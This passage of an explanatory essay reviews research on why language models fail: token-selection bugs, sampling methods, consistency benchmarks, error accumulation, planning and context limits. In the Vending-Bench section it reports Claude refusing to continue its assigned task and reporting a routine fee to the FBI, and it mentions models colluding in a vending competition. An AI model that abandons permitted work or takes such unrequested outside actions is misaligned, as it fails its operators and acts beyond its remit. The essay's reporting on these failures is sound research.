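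The third bug could remove the most probable token. Claude runs on many chips, and the software has to compare probabilities held on different ones. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable, and that token was sometimes dropped. Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code, believed they had fixed the cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. Because of the bug, a prompt that worked on one request could fail when sent again.

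A user who saw only the replies might have concluded that Claude confused English with Thai, but the trained models had not changed. Ordinary sampling does not have these faults, so the episode shows what a broken selection step can do but not how often random draws cause failures. Anthropic said its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which is a reason not to exaggerate the effect of one bad token. In other cases, though, a later error may build on an earlier one.

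### Better ways of choosing

Early work on sampling was mostly about repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that methods that search for the most probable text produce bland or incoherent writing that can get stuck in loops. They proposed nucleus sampling, which excludes unlikely tokens.

Even then, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argued in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* that the model was at fault, because standard training gives too much probability to repeated sequences and common words. When they changed the training to penalise these, the model wrote less repetitive text, even when the software searched for the most probable continuation. Human judges preferred its output to text produced by nucleus sampling.

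nost had practical experience of several samplers. When a reader asked whether a better one might be the missing ingredient, nost replied that a newer method, typical sampling, had been worse than nost's own sampler. Users had noticed the difference, and nost switched back after a few days. In nost's experience the choice of sampler mattered a great deal for avoiding repetition but had brought no meaningful gains elsewhere. This was one person's impression of models from that period, and later experiments on mathematics give a more mixed picture.

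*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) provides the best evidence for the sampling explanation. Its method, power sampling, raises the probability of each whole answer to a power, usually 4, whereas low temperature applies the power to one token at a time. In the Snape example, the fourth power of 0.40 is 0.0256 and the fourth power of 0.30 is 0.0081, so power sampling gives "Snape did" a probability of 0.0256 / (0.0256 + 2 × 0.0081), or 61%. A temperature of 0.25 also uses the fourth power, but it compares the first words, "Snape" at 0.40 and "It" at 0.60, so the probability of the correct answer falls to 16%.

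No computer could list every possible long answer, so Karan and Du use an approximation. The software writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps the old or the new version, using a rule that favours the more probable one. After ten such rewrites, it adds the next block. The method needs no further training and no answer key, but it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

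The comparison used MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last column gives the same models' results after reinforcement learning on similar problems.

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

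Power sampling halved the first model's failure rate, from 50.4% to 25.2%, without changing the network, so the way tokens were chosen caused a large share of the errors on these problems. Lowering the temperature accounted for most of the improvement, 19.4 of the 25.2 percentage points.

Karan and Du also report that power sampling beat reinforcement learning by 59.8 points for Phi-3.5-mini on a set of programming problems. That comparison overstates their method's advantage, because the reinforcement learning used mathematics problems and cut the model's programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

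The gains from power sampling are smaller when it is compared with ordinary sampling at a lower temperature. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it on a newer base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, against ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6. Accuracy on MATH500 was 71.1% with ordinary sampling, 71.8% when always taking the most likely token, 73.5% with power sampling, and 84.4% with reinforcement learning.

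On AIME, a harder mathematics competition, power sampling scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems and 13.8% on the 2025 ones. Taking the most likely token gave 16.7% and 13.3%, or only five and four problems out of 30. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored about 23% in both years. Power sampling also raised the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues separates bad draws from bad probabilities more directly. They ran the base model alongside its trained version. When the two disagreed about the most likely next token, which happened at about 4% of positions, the software used the trained model's choice. Everywhere else it drew at random from the base model's probabilities. On 120 AIME problems, this raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. About 96% of the tokens were still drawn at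 random, so those draws can't have done much harm.

The researchers then checked whether removing the randomness at the other 4% would be enough. The trained model almost always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Using the base model's own most likely token at the later points of disagreement raised it only to 14.7%, compared with 18.4% when the trained model's tokens were used. At the points that mattered most, the base model usually gave a worse token a higher probability, so improving its probabilities would have been more reliable than hoping for a luckier draw.

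Researchers still disagree about how useful power sampling is. Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, made it 7 to 40 times faster, with accuracy comparable to the original method. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that drawing several answers and keeping the best-scoring one often does as well or better. On a set of hard science questions, one base model scored 32.2% that way and 28.0% with the faster power sampler. The paper concluded that power sampling helps only if the model already leans towards good answers. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) warns that repeated answers can settle on a stable consensus that is wrong.

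### An exam in easy questions

Tasks that people find easy are a better place to look for odd failures than mathematics competitions, which most people would fail too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a November study from Google, tested 18 models on such tasks. In one, the model is shown a picture and has to count the coffee mugs in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

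The exam has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but require the same skill. About 58% of the prompts include an image. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original prompt. They also chose prompts that at least one of a panel of earlier models had failed, so the scores do not show how often models fail at everyday questions.

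Each model answered every prompt six times, without tools and at its provider's default sampling settings. From the six answers, the researchers calculated several scores:

- pass@1 is the chance that a single run is right.
- pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four runs of a prompt is right.
- pass^4 is the chance that all four runs of a prompt are right.
- Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of 16 runs is right, with four runs for each prompt in the family.
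- Family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 of those runs are right.

A single failure lowers the last score sharply. If a model gets one prompt right in five of its six runs, only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four runs avoid the failure, so that prompt's pass^4 is 33%. The whole family then also scores 33%, even if the model never fails the other three prompts.

The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on pass@1 and 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Of the 18 models, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4 score, at 92.4%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 18.6%.

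### Chance or a fixed gap

Failures that happen every time can cause a drop similar to the one from 97% to 86%, even though that drop looks like the result of small random risks adding up over many attempts.

Suppose a model gets 97% of single runs right. If each run has an independent 3% chance of failing, the chance of getting all four prompts in a family right, with one run each, is 0.97^4, or 88.5%. If instead the model always fails the same 3% of prompts, about 16 of the 544, and never fails the others, it gets every prompt right in 120 of the 136 families, or 88%, assuming each failed prompt is in a different family. A score based on one run per prompt can't distinguish these two cases.

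Running each prompt four times can distinguish independent slips from fixed failures. If the slips are independent, each family now has 16 chances to be spoiled, and the score falls to 0.97^16, or 61%. If the failures are fixed, they spoil the same 16 families as before, and the score stays at 88%. The table shows the same calculation for each leading model, using its own pass@1.

| Model | pass@1 | Family pass^4 if slips were independent | Family pass^4 if the same prompts always failed | Actual family pass^4 |
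|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 91% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 89% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 87% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 87% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 82% | 80.5% |

All five results are much closer to the fixed pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra can do slightly better than that column predicts because two failed prompts in the same family count as only one failed family. The independent column assumes that every prompt is equally likely to fail, so a model that fails often on a few prompts and never on the rest would also do better than it predicts.

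Chance explains few of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures on single prompts. Its pass@4 was 97.9% and its pass^4 was 97.5%, so it almost never solved about 2% of the prompts and solved nearly all the others every time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was far less consistent, with a pass@4 of 83.6% and a pass^4 of 52.6%. Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half of the average shortfall in family pass^4 across all 18 models to prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half to prompts that it failed only sometimes.

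Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, and cite the near-perfect family pass@4 scores. Those scores are weak support, because a model needs only one success in 16 runs over four prompts. It could fail three of the prompts every time and still score 100%.

The pattern of failures within families is better evidence. Each of the top 12 models failed just one prompt in 61% to 85% of the families where it had any failures, and solved the other three in all six runs. A model that lacked the skill altogether would not do that. Different models also tended to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three prompts together led to only 11 failures. It is very unlikely that so many models would fail the same prompt through independent random draws,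 so something in the prompt's details must have caused the failures.

Misreading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, including 31% in which the model misjudged a position, direction or path and 23% in which it miscounted objects. Claude Fable 5.2, which sorted the errors, was one of the models under test, but a second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, put the visual share at 72%.

Some of the text failures look more like unlucky random word choices. The judge found 132 slips in simple text procedures, 111 of them by the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the response worked out the correct result and then gave a different final answer. Checking whether an unlikely word choice caused a slip would require the token probabilities. The study also did not vary the temperature, so it measures how much the answers changed from run to run but not how many failures a different setting would remove.

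### Bias and variance

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) use an older statistical method to separate consistent errors from inconsistent ones, splitting a model's error into bias squared and variance. Bias comes from leaning towards a particular wrong answer, and variance comes from giving different answers on different runs.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and a model gets a question right with probability p. Its average squared error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² is bias and p(1 − p) is variance. If the model has a 3% chance of failing each question, its error of 0.03 is 0.0009 bias and 0.0291 variance, so variance makes up 97% of it. If it always fails the same 3% of questions and gets the rest right, the average error is also 0.03, but all of it is bias. The researchers use a squared error of this kind for programming tasks and a related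 formula for multiple-choice questions.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, with at least 30 runs per question in most cases. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This could be because harder questions need more reasoning, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average but still much less consistent.

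Random token choice explains only part of this variance. For the two main multiple-choice tests, the researchers also changed the worked examples in the prompt from run to run. A model sensitive to those examples would give different answers even at temperature zero.

Combining many answers reduces variance but not bias. Hägele and colleagues showed this with o4-mini on difficult science questions, using 320 answers to each. When they averaged the probabilities from several answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number averaged. Averaging 32 answers left about one thirty-second of the variance of a single answer, but the bias did not change. If the answer a model gives most often is wrong, combining more of its answers will not correct it.

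Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed the same or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. The result for easy questions fits Humanity's First Exam, where the weakest models were erratic and the best one failed almost the same prompts every time.

Extra reasoning had a similar effect in the exam. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 14 tokens of reasoning at its low setting and 204 at its highest tested setting, and its pass^4 rose from 90.7% to 97.5%. Its pass@4 was 97.9% at both settings, so the longer reasoning removed most of the inconsistency but did not reduce the share of prompts that the model almost never solved.

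## Do models fail because they cannot take back a mistake?

An unlucky token does little harm if the model recovers from it, but janus argued in 2021 that GPT-3 usually could not. Every later token depends on the ones already sampled, and the text looks the same whether the model gave a token a 2% or a 100% chance. The model cannot take back a token unless the prompt provides a way to do so. janus therefore blamed the sampling process, rather than the model, for many of GPT-3's delusions, because sampling turns a guess into an established fact.

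In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, GPT-3 is writing a story set in the Victorian era, and a character takes out her mobile phone. A novelist would delete the phone, but GPT-3 can only continue, and it does so as if a person had written the text so far. A person might put a phone in a Victorian story because the scene is a dream or a simulation, so the characters start to discuss the inconsistencies in their world and wonder whether they are dreaming.

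An example with invented numbers shows why this is a sensible continuation. Suppose that, before the phone appears, there is a 98% chance that the text is an ordinary historical story and a 2% chance that it is a dream story. A phone appears at this point in one ordinary story in 10,000, by mistake, and in one dream story in 20. The chance of an ordinary story with a phone is 0.98 × 0.0001, or 0.000098, and the chance of a dream story with a phone is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001. Once the phone has appeared, the text is about ten times as likely to be a dream story as an ordinary one.

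Similarly, after repeating a sentence many times, GPT-3 sometimes added that this was an example of text produced by a language model. Its training text included online discussions of GPT-2, an earlier model that often got stuck in such loops, so a loop was good evidence that the text came from one of those discussions.

janus's argument explains what happens after the phone appears. It does not explain why a phone was likely enough to be drawn in the first place.

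### How small errors add up

If a mistake is permanent, long tasks are much harder than short ones. If a model gets each step of a 100-step task right with probability p, its chance of getting them all right is p^100. janus calculated this chance for three values of p. The last column shows the task length at which the chance of success falls to one half, using the formula ln(0.5) / ln(p) from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025).

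| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

janus drew an optimistic conclusion from these figures. A model could improve gradually at single steps and then quite suddenly become useful for whole tasks. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who has long criticised language models, used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk to argue that models of this kind are "doomed".

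The calculation assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong, that errors are independent, and that the model never repairs one. It also treats every error as fatal. nost questioned this last assumption, because a page of prose also takes hundreds of steps, yet the quality of models' prose had improved smoothly as they grew. nost's explanation was that a word can be a little strange without ruining the page, and that most steps in ordinary writing are so easy that even small models almost always get them right. The calculation therefore suits a long sum better than a story, though some errors, such as a phone where none belongs, may still ruin a story.

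### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the error rate stays the same throughout a task. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

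All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without writing out any working, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, which the simple formula does not account for.

Accuracy might have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. With no wrong answers in the history, the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length had some effect. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi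 K2, were nearly perfect after 100 turns when the history had no mistakes, but they too got worse when it did.

This strongly supports janus, because the network and the question stayed the same and only the earlier answers changed. The likely reason is that models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going. That helps when a prompt contains good examples, but it also makes a model more likely to follow a column of wrong sums with another wrong sum.

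But when the Qwen3 models reasoned in writing before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may make a model aim for the right answer more than for a likely continuation. Or the model may work out each turn afresh, since the software removed its earlier reasoning and its new reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models that did not reason, which favours the second explanation. If it is right, the reasoning models avoided the effect by ignoring their old mistakes rather than finding and correcting them. Asking ordinary models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

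Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without written working, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add even four numbers from the list. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, could add over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176, each with at least 80% accuracy. If errors were independent and permanent, GPT-5's result would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 additions. These were the leading models of 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the limits of current ones.

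### A generator without a critic

nost agreed that GPT-3 could not go back on a mistake, but thought this was a sign of a missing part. Looking at their own thinking, nost saw a game between two players. A generator, which nost called a "babbler", produces an inner monologue that sounds plausible. After a while a critic stops it and asks whether the argument makes sense, whether it proves too much, and whether there are counterexamples. The critic rejects most of what it hears, and the generator tries again.

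The critic has to wait because nobody can judge an argument from its first few words. In a person, nothing is final while the generator runs, so the critic can throw out the whole passage. GPT-3 cannot take back a token, so by the time there is enough text to show that an argument is bad, the argument is already in the output. nost thought that the human brain also contains something like GPT, and took it as weak evidence that the brain seems to use it inside a larger procedure rather than alone.

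All of this rests on introspection, and people differ. A later commenter in the thread recognised the process from writing and working through proofs, but said they could reason fluently towards a goal in conversation with almost no planning. To that commenter, a single uncorrected run of GPT-3 could already look like abstract reasoning.

A reasoning model has a critic to some extent, because it can reject an attempt in its working and start again before it answers. The bad attempt and its rejection both stay in the text, but the answer can leave the mistake out. Errors therefore need not be permanent, even though the model generates one token at a time in the same loop as GPT-3. A base model is less likely to reject its own attempts, because it is trained mostly on published text, and most authors remove their false starts before they publish.

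A critic of this kind can help only as far as the network can recognise a mistake and produce something better. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, examined the working that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote while solving puzzles. On easy puzzles it often found the right solution early but went on to explore wrong ones. On puzzles of medium difficulty it tried wrong solutions first and found the right one later, as a generator with an effective critic should. On hard puzzles it found no correct solution and often stuck to an early wrong one for the rest of its working.

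A model can also identify a mistake too late, as when GPT-4o identified its failed ABAB rhyme only after giving the verse as its answer.

### Plans that training never taught

Even a perfect critic can only choose among the drafts it receives. If the generator has never learned how to plan, the drafts may all be bad. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) distinguishes this problem from errors that accumulate during writing.

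When errors accumulate, the model may have learned a good plan but failed to carry it out. It would still choose correctly at almost any point, so a program that checks the text and backtracks after an error could recover the plan. The second problem arises in training, where the model may never learn to choose correctly.

In standard training, the model predicts each token after seeing the correct tokens before it, even if it would have written different ones. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this can teach the model a shortcut. They demonstrated this with a maze in which several arms lead out from a centre. The task is to write the path from the centre to a goal at the end of one arm.

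In an invented example, the centre is 7, one arm runs 7, 12, 45, 3, and the other runs 7, 88, 20, 61. The model receives the links between neighbouring points in random order and has to reach 61. Only the first step, to 88, is difficult, and a person could find it by working backwards from 61. In training, however, the model is given 88 before it must predict 20, so it only has to look for the link that starts at 88. It soon learns to do this for all the later points, and then learns nothing from them about how to choose an arm. That leaves only the first step to learn from, and to get it right the model would have to discover the whole chain of backward steps at once, with no reward for discovering part of it.

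The researchers trained several networks on 200,000 mazes each. The networks learned the training mazes perfectly, but on new mazes of the same shape they chose the arm at random. They were right about half the time with two arms and a fifth of the time with five. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, as the shortcut would lead them to do. But when the training answers ran backwards, from the goal to the centre, the networks learned the task. This shows that they could represent the solution, but the original order of the answers had prevented them from learning it.

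Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories. A novel may begin with a conflict, go on to a backstory and end with a resolution that depends on the backstory. A novelist has to decide on the backstory before writing the conflict. A model in training sees both before it predicts the resolution, so it can learn to deduce the ending without learning to plan for it. They conjecture that such a model would invent arbitrary conflicts and backstories, then resolve them with a contrived ending. Turning a Victorian scene into a dream looks like such an ending, but janus's explanation predicts it equally well. If janus is right, the model should continue the Victorian story normally once the phone is deleted, whereas a model that never learned to plan will probably soon make another mistake.

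The maze experiment used fairly small networks and an artificial task, and nobody has shown that the same shortcut causes odd failures in commercial models. Reasoning models can also get around the problem by working backwards from the goal in their written reasoning, then copying out the path in the right order. Reinforcement learning can reward them for this because it scores the finished attempt.

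### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The Apple study became famous for its claim that reasoning models collapse on hard puzzles. One was the Towers of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks has 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

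Shojaee and colleagues tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Close to that point, the models started to write out less of their reasoning, though they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the algorithm for solving the puzzle did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

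The most widely shared reply was Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus. According to The Decoder, Lawsen had meant it as a joke and it was full of errors. Some of its points still needed an answer:

- Long solutions may not fit. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 disks. Some models stopped early and gave a reason, such as "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".
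- Some puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river under restrictions on who may be left together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, it is impossible.
- Several models could write a short program that solved the Towers of Hanoi with 15 disks, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

The point about impossible puzzles was correct, and Apple's researchers now rely only on River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The point about output limits was weaker. Most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, and Lawsen conceded in a revised version that puzzles of that size were well below the limit. Apple's researchers added that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 of 255. A model limited only by output length would have made correct moves until it stopped.

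They also tested whether random sampling was to blame. At temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely token, DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the eight-disk puzzles. With ordinary sampling it solved 18.2% of them and failed completely only at nine disks. So random sampling did not cause the collapse. Errors could still have accumulated, though, because a model can also make mistakes at temperature zero.

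The simple arithmetic predicts much of the collapse between eight and nine disks, even without a sudden loss of ability. To solve 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, a model needs an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. At the same accuracy, it would solve about 3% of the nine-disk puzzles, or fewer than one in 25 attempts on average.

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) found that a formula assuming independent errors does not fit the data well, and offered a different one. At each step the network should attend to only a few earlier tokens, but it also gives a little weight to irrelevant ones. In this model, the resulting small disturbances add up over the task, and the network writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. The table compares the two formulas, with both set to give 50% at 100 steps. In the new formula, the number of directions in which an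 error can go is fixed at two.

| Length of task | Independent errors | Build-up to a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 steps | 71% | 94% |
| 100 steps | 50% | 50% |
| 200 steps | 25% | 16% |

In the second column, accuracy is near perfect and then drops steeply, which looks much more like a collapse. The formula matched the results well for most of eight tasks and three models, including a version of the Towers of Hanoi in which the prompt specified which disk to move at every step. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, possibly because that model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. When the prompt prescribed one method, the formula worked again. The good fit shows that a gradual process can produce a failure that looks sudden, though it does not prove that the mechanism is right.

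In their account, which adds to janus's, choosing a definite token at each step also removes any disturbance too small to change the choice. Writing down a correct token therefore protects the next step from noise, even though being unable to take back a wrong one is a problem.

Accumulating errors do not explain everything Apple found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake within 50 moves on a 12-disk puzzle but got past 100 moves with ten disks. The models also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) later tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable versions of River Crossing. Length was a poor guide to difficulty for this puzzle. The model had little trouble with the small puzzles that use a two-person boat, and it reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat for four. It struggled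 with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

The same researchers asked Gemini to solve the Towers of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. It still began to fail at around eight disks, which is further evidence that output limits are not the only cause. But the test does not distinguish poor reasoning from accumulated errors, because a mistake in one stage carried over uncorrected into the next. When two copies of the model worked together in a dialogue, they did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly.

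By this stage both sides accept that the models often know the method but fail to carry it out. They disagree about whether that counts as a failure of reasoning. Apple's researchers count carrying out steps reliably as part of reasoning, and compare a model that uses a tool to a student who wants software to do the integrals in an exam. Lawrence Chan of the evaluation group METR, quoted by The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge the model without a code interpreter when even ordinary chatbots come with one. He also sees the models' shorter working on hard puzzles as good judgement, since writing out thousands of moves by hand is a poor way to solve them. That would explain why a model stops or suggests a program, but not why it submits a wrong list of moves.

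### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The solution took 1,048,575 moves and contained no errors.

Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. An outside program repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other, then went on to the next move. The program also threw away any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Very long answers were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for short ones.

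With an error rate of one in 1,000 and no voting, the chance of a million correct moves is practically zero. With voting, a wrong move has to get three votes ahead of the right one to be chosen. If p is the chance of a correct vote and all the wrong votes agree, the right move wins with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)³). For p = 0.999, the wrong move wins about once in a billion moves, so all million moves are correct about 99.9% of the time.

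Small steps are as important as the votes. If each answer covered 1,000 moves, only 37% of answers would be completely right even at 99.9% accuracy per move, and the program would need many more answers to find a winner. This may partly explain why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped only a little when models had to do many additions in one turn.

Voting cannot correct an answer that is wrong every time, so errors in the votes also need to be independent. In two trial runs over 10,000 positions, GPT-4.1-mini made no mistake at the same position in both. The pattern was less clear in the full run, where one move took 18 rounds of voting.

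The network itself had the ability to choose the next move from a given position and strategy. The outside program that counts votes has no information about the puzzle and cannot produce a correct move. It can pick one out only because the model already produces that move more often than any wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, though they took the one that models themselves most often suggest.

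The whole system, rather than the network alone, can carry out a million moves in a row. The program divided the task, passed on the position of the disks, and compared several answers before committing to a move. That comparison is a crude version of the job nost gave to the critic. The network already had the algorithm for a single move, and the researchers added the part missing from the system around it without changing the network. The result therefore doesn't count as a success in a test of whether a model can follow a long procedure unaided.

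Voting would not help with the star-shaped maze. With two arms, the network chooses each one about half the time, so the arm that eventually got three votes ahead would be the wrong one about half the time. A program that followed each path to its end could reject the wrong arm, but it would be doing the planning that the network never learned.

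## Do models fail because of limits on context and memory?

In the million-move solution to the Towers of Hanoi, the model kept nothing between calls, so the outside program had to supply the disks' positions with each call. People often explain odd failures by saying that the model forgot. This explanation can mean four different things, which predict different failures.

| Explanation | When failures should occur | What should prevent them |
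|---|---|---|
| The text has left the context window | Only once the conversation or document has outgrown the window | A larger window |
| The text is in the window, but the model does not find it | When the passage is in an awkward place or resembles others, so that the model cannot repeat it on request | Pointing the model to the passage |
| The model finds the text, but length harms its reasoning | In long inputs, even when the model can repeat the passage word for word | Copying the passage into a short new prompt |
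| Nothing carries over between sessions | When a task depends on an earlier session | Notes, or further training |

### How far larger windows have helped

GPT-3's context window held 2,048 tokens. According to AI Central's *The million token models*, GPT-4 passed 32,000 in 2023, and five leading models reached one million in one quarter in early 2026. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1. It equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million is about 2,500 pages. LM Market Cap's *Large Context Window AI Models* lists 1.1 million for OpenAI's GPT Astra and 2 million for xAI's Grok 4.20.

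Gwern had good reason to suspect GPT-3's short context window when the model failed. Once a story or chat ran past a few pages, the model could lose a character's name or an instruction from the first page. Context windows are now about 500 times as large and can hold several novels, so this no longer explains failures in ordinary chats and stories.

The size of the context window never explained most of the failures in this debate. The question about the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" takes up one line and the kiwi problem only a few, so a larger window can't help with either. Even in the Harry Potter text, Dumbledore dies shortly before he reappears in the hospital wing, so his death was almost certainly still in GPT-3's window.

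The context window still matters when a model works on its own for days or weeks, because the record of its work can run to tens of millions of tokens.

### A vending machine and the FBI

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests models on such long tasks by giving them a simulated vending machine to run. The model starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices, collect the cash and tell an assistant program when to stock the machine. Each job is easy, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses around 25 million tokens. At each step the model sees only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, though it can keep notes in a scratchpad and two kinds of database.

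Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, finishing its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. The one person who tried the task worked for five hours and ended with $844. But every model had runs that failed, and in at least one run Claude sold nothing.

In Claude's shortest run, it tried to stock the machine before its order had arrived. When that failed, it wrote to an imaginary executive team about a "critical system failure" and declared the business closed. The simulation kept charging $2 a day, which Claude reported to the FBI as an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". When the software prompted it to continue its mission, it refused, because "the business is dead, and this is now solely a law enforcement matter." A person would probably have checked the stock again later that day.

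Backlund and Petersson asked whether full memory caused such breakdowns. For nine models, they compared the average day sales stopped with the average day the 30,000-token memory filled up. The correlation was only 0.167, and they concluded that memory limits were not the cause.

That figure depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, long before its memory filled on day 111. The correlation for the other eight models is 0.81. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory had filled, as expected if losing text caused the failures. However, a model that does little each day will take longer both to fill its memory and to stop selling, which could produce a correlation by itself.

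Other findings better support the paper's conclusion that the breakdowns don't come from memory limits. GPT-4o mini did worse with more memory when tested with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, though each setting had only five runs and the results varied a lot. The breakdowns also usually began when the model misread a recent email, rather than when it lost an old one. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the model acted on the morning of that date as if the goods had already come. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up, then reread an old email hundreds of messages later, noticed the date and started selling again.

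Newer models do much better. *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version, adds dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the top models use their tools consistently throughout, even though the software trims their context to 69,000 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 led with an average of $7,204. In a version where models run competing vending machines, Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

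Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* quotes an estimate from Andon Labs, which runs the test, that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in a year. The estimate doesn't appear to be based on a person's actual result in the simulation, and competition probably lowers profits. Still, it suggests that the best models now run the business steadily but not very well, which is a more human kind of failure than writing to the FBI.

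### Finding a passage

A model can also miss a passage that is inside its context window. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Nelson Liu and colleagues of older models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The models did best when the information they needed was at the start or end of the input, and their accuracy fell by more than 30% when it was in the middle.

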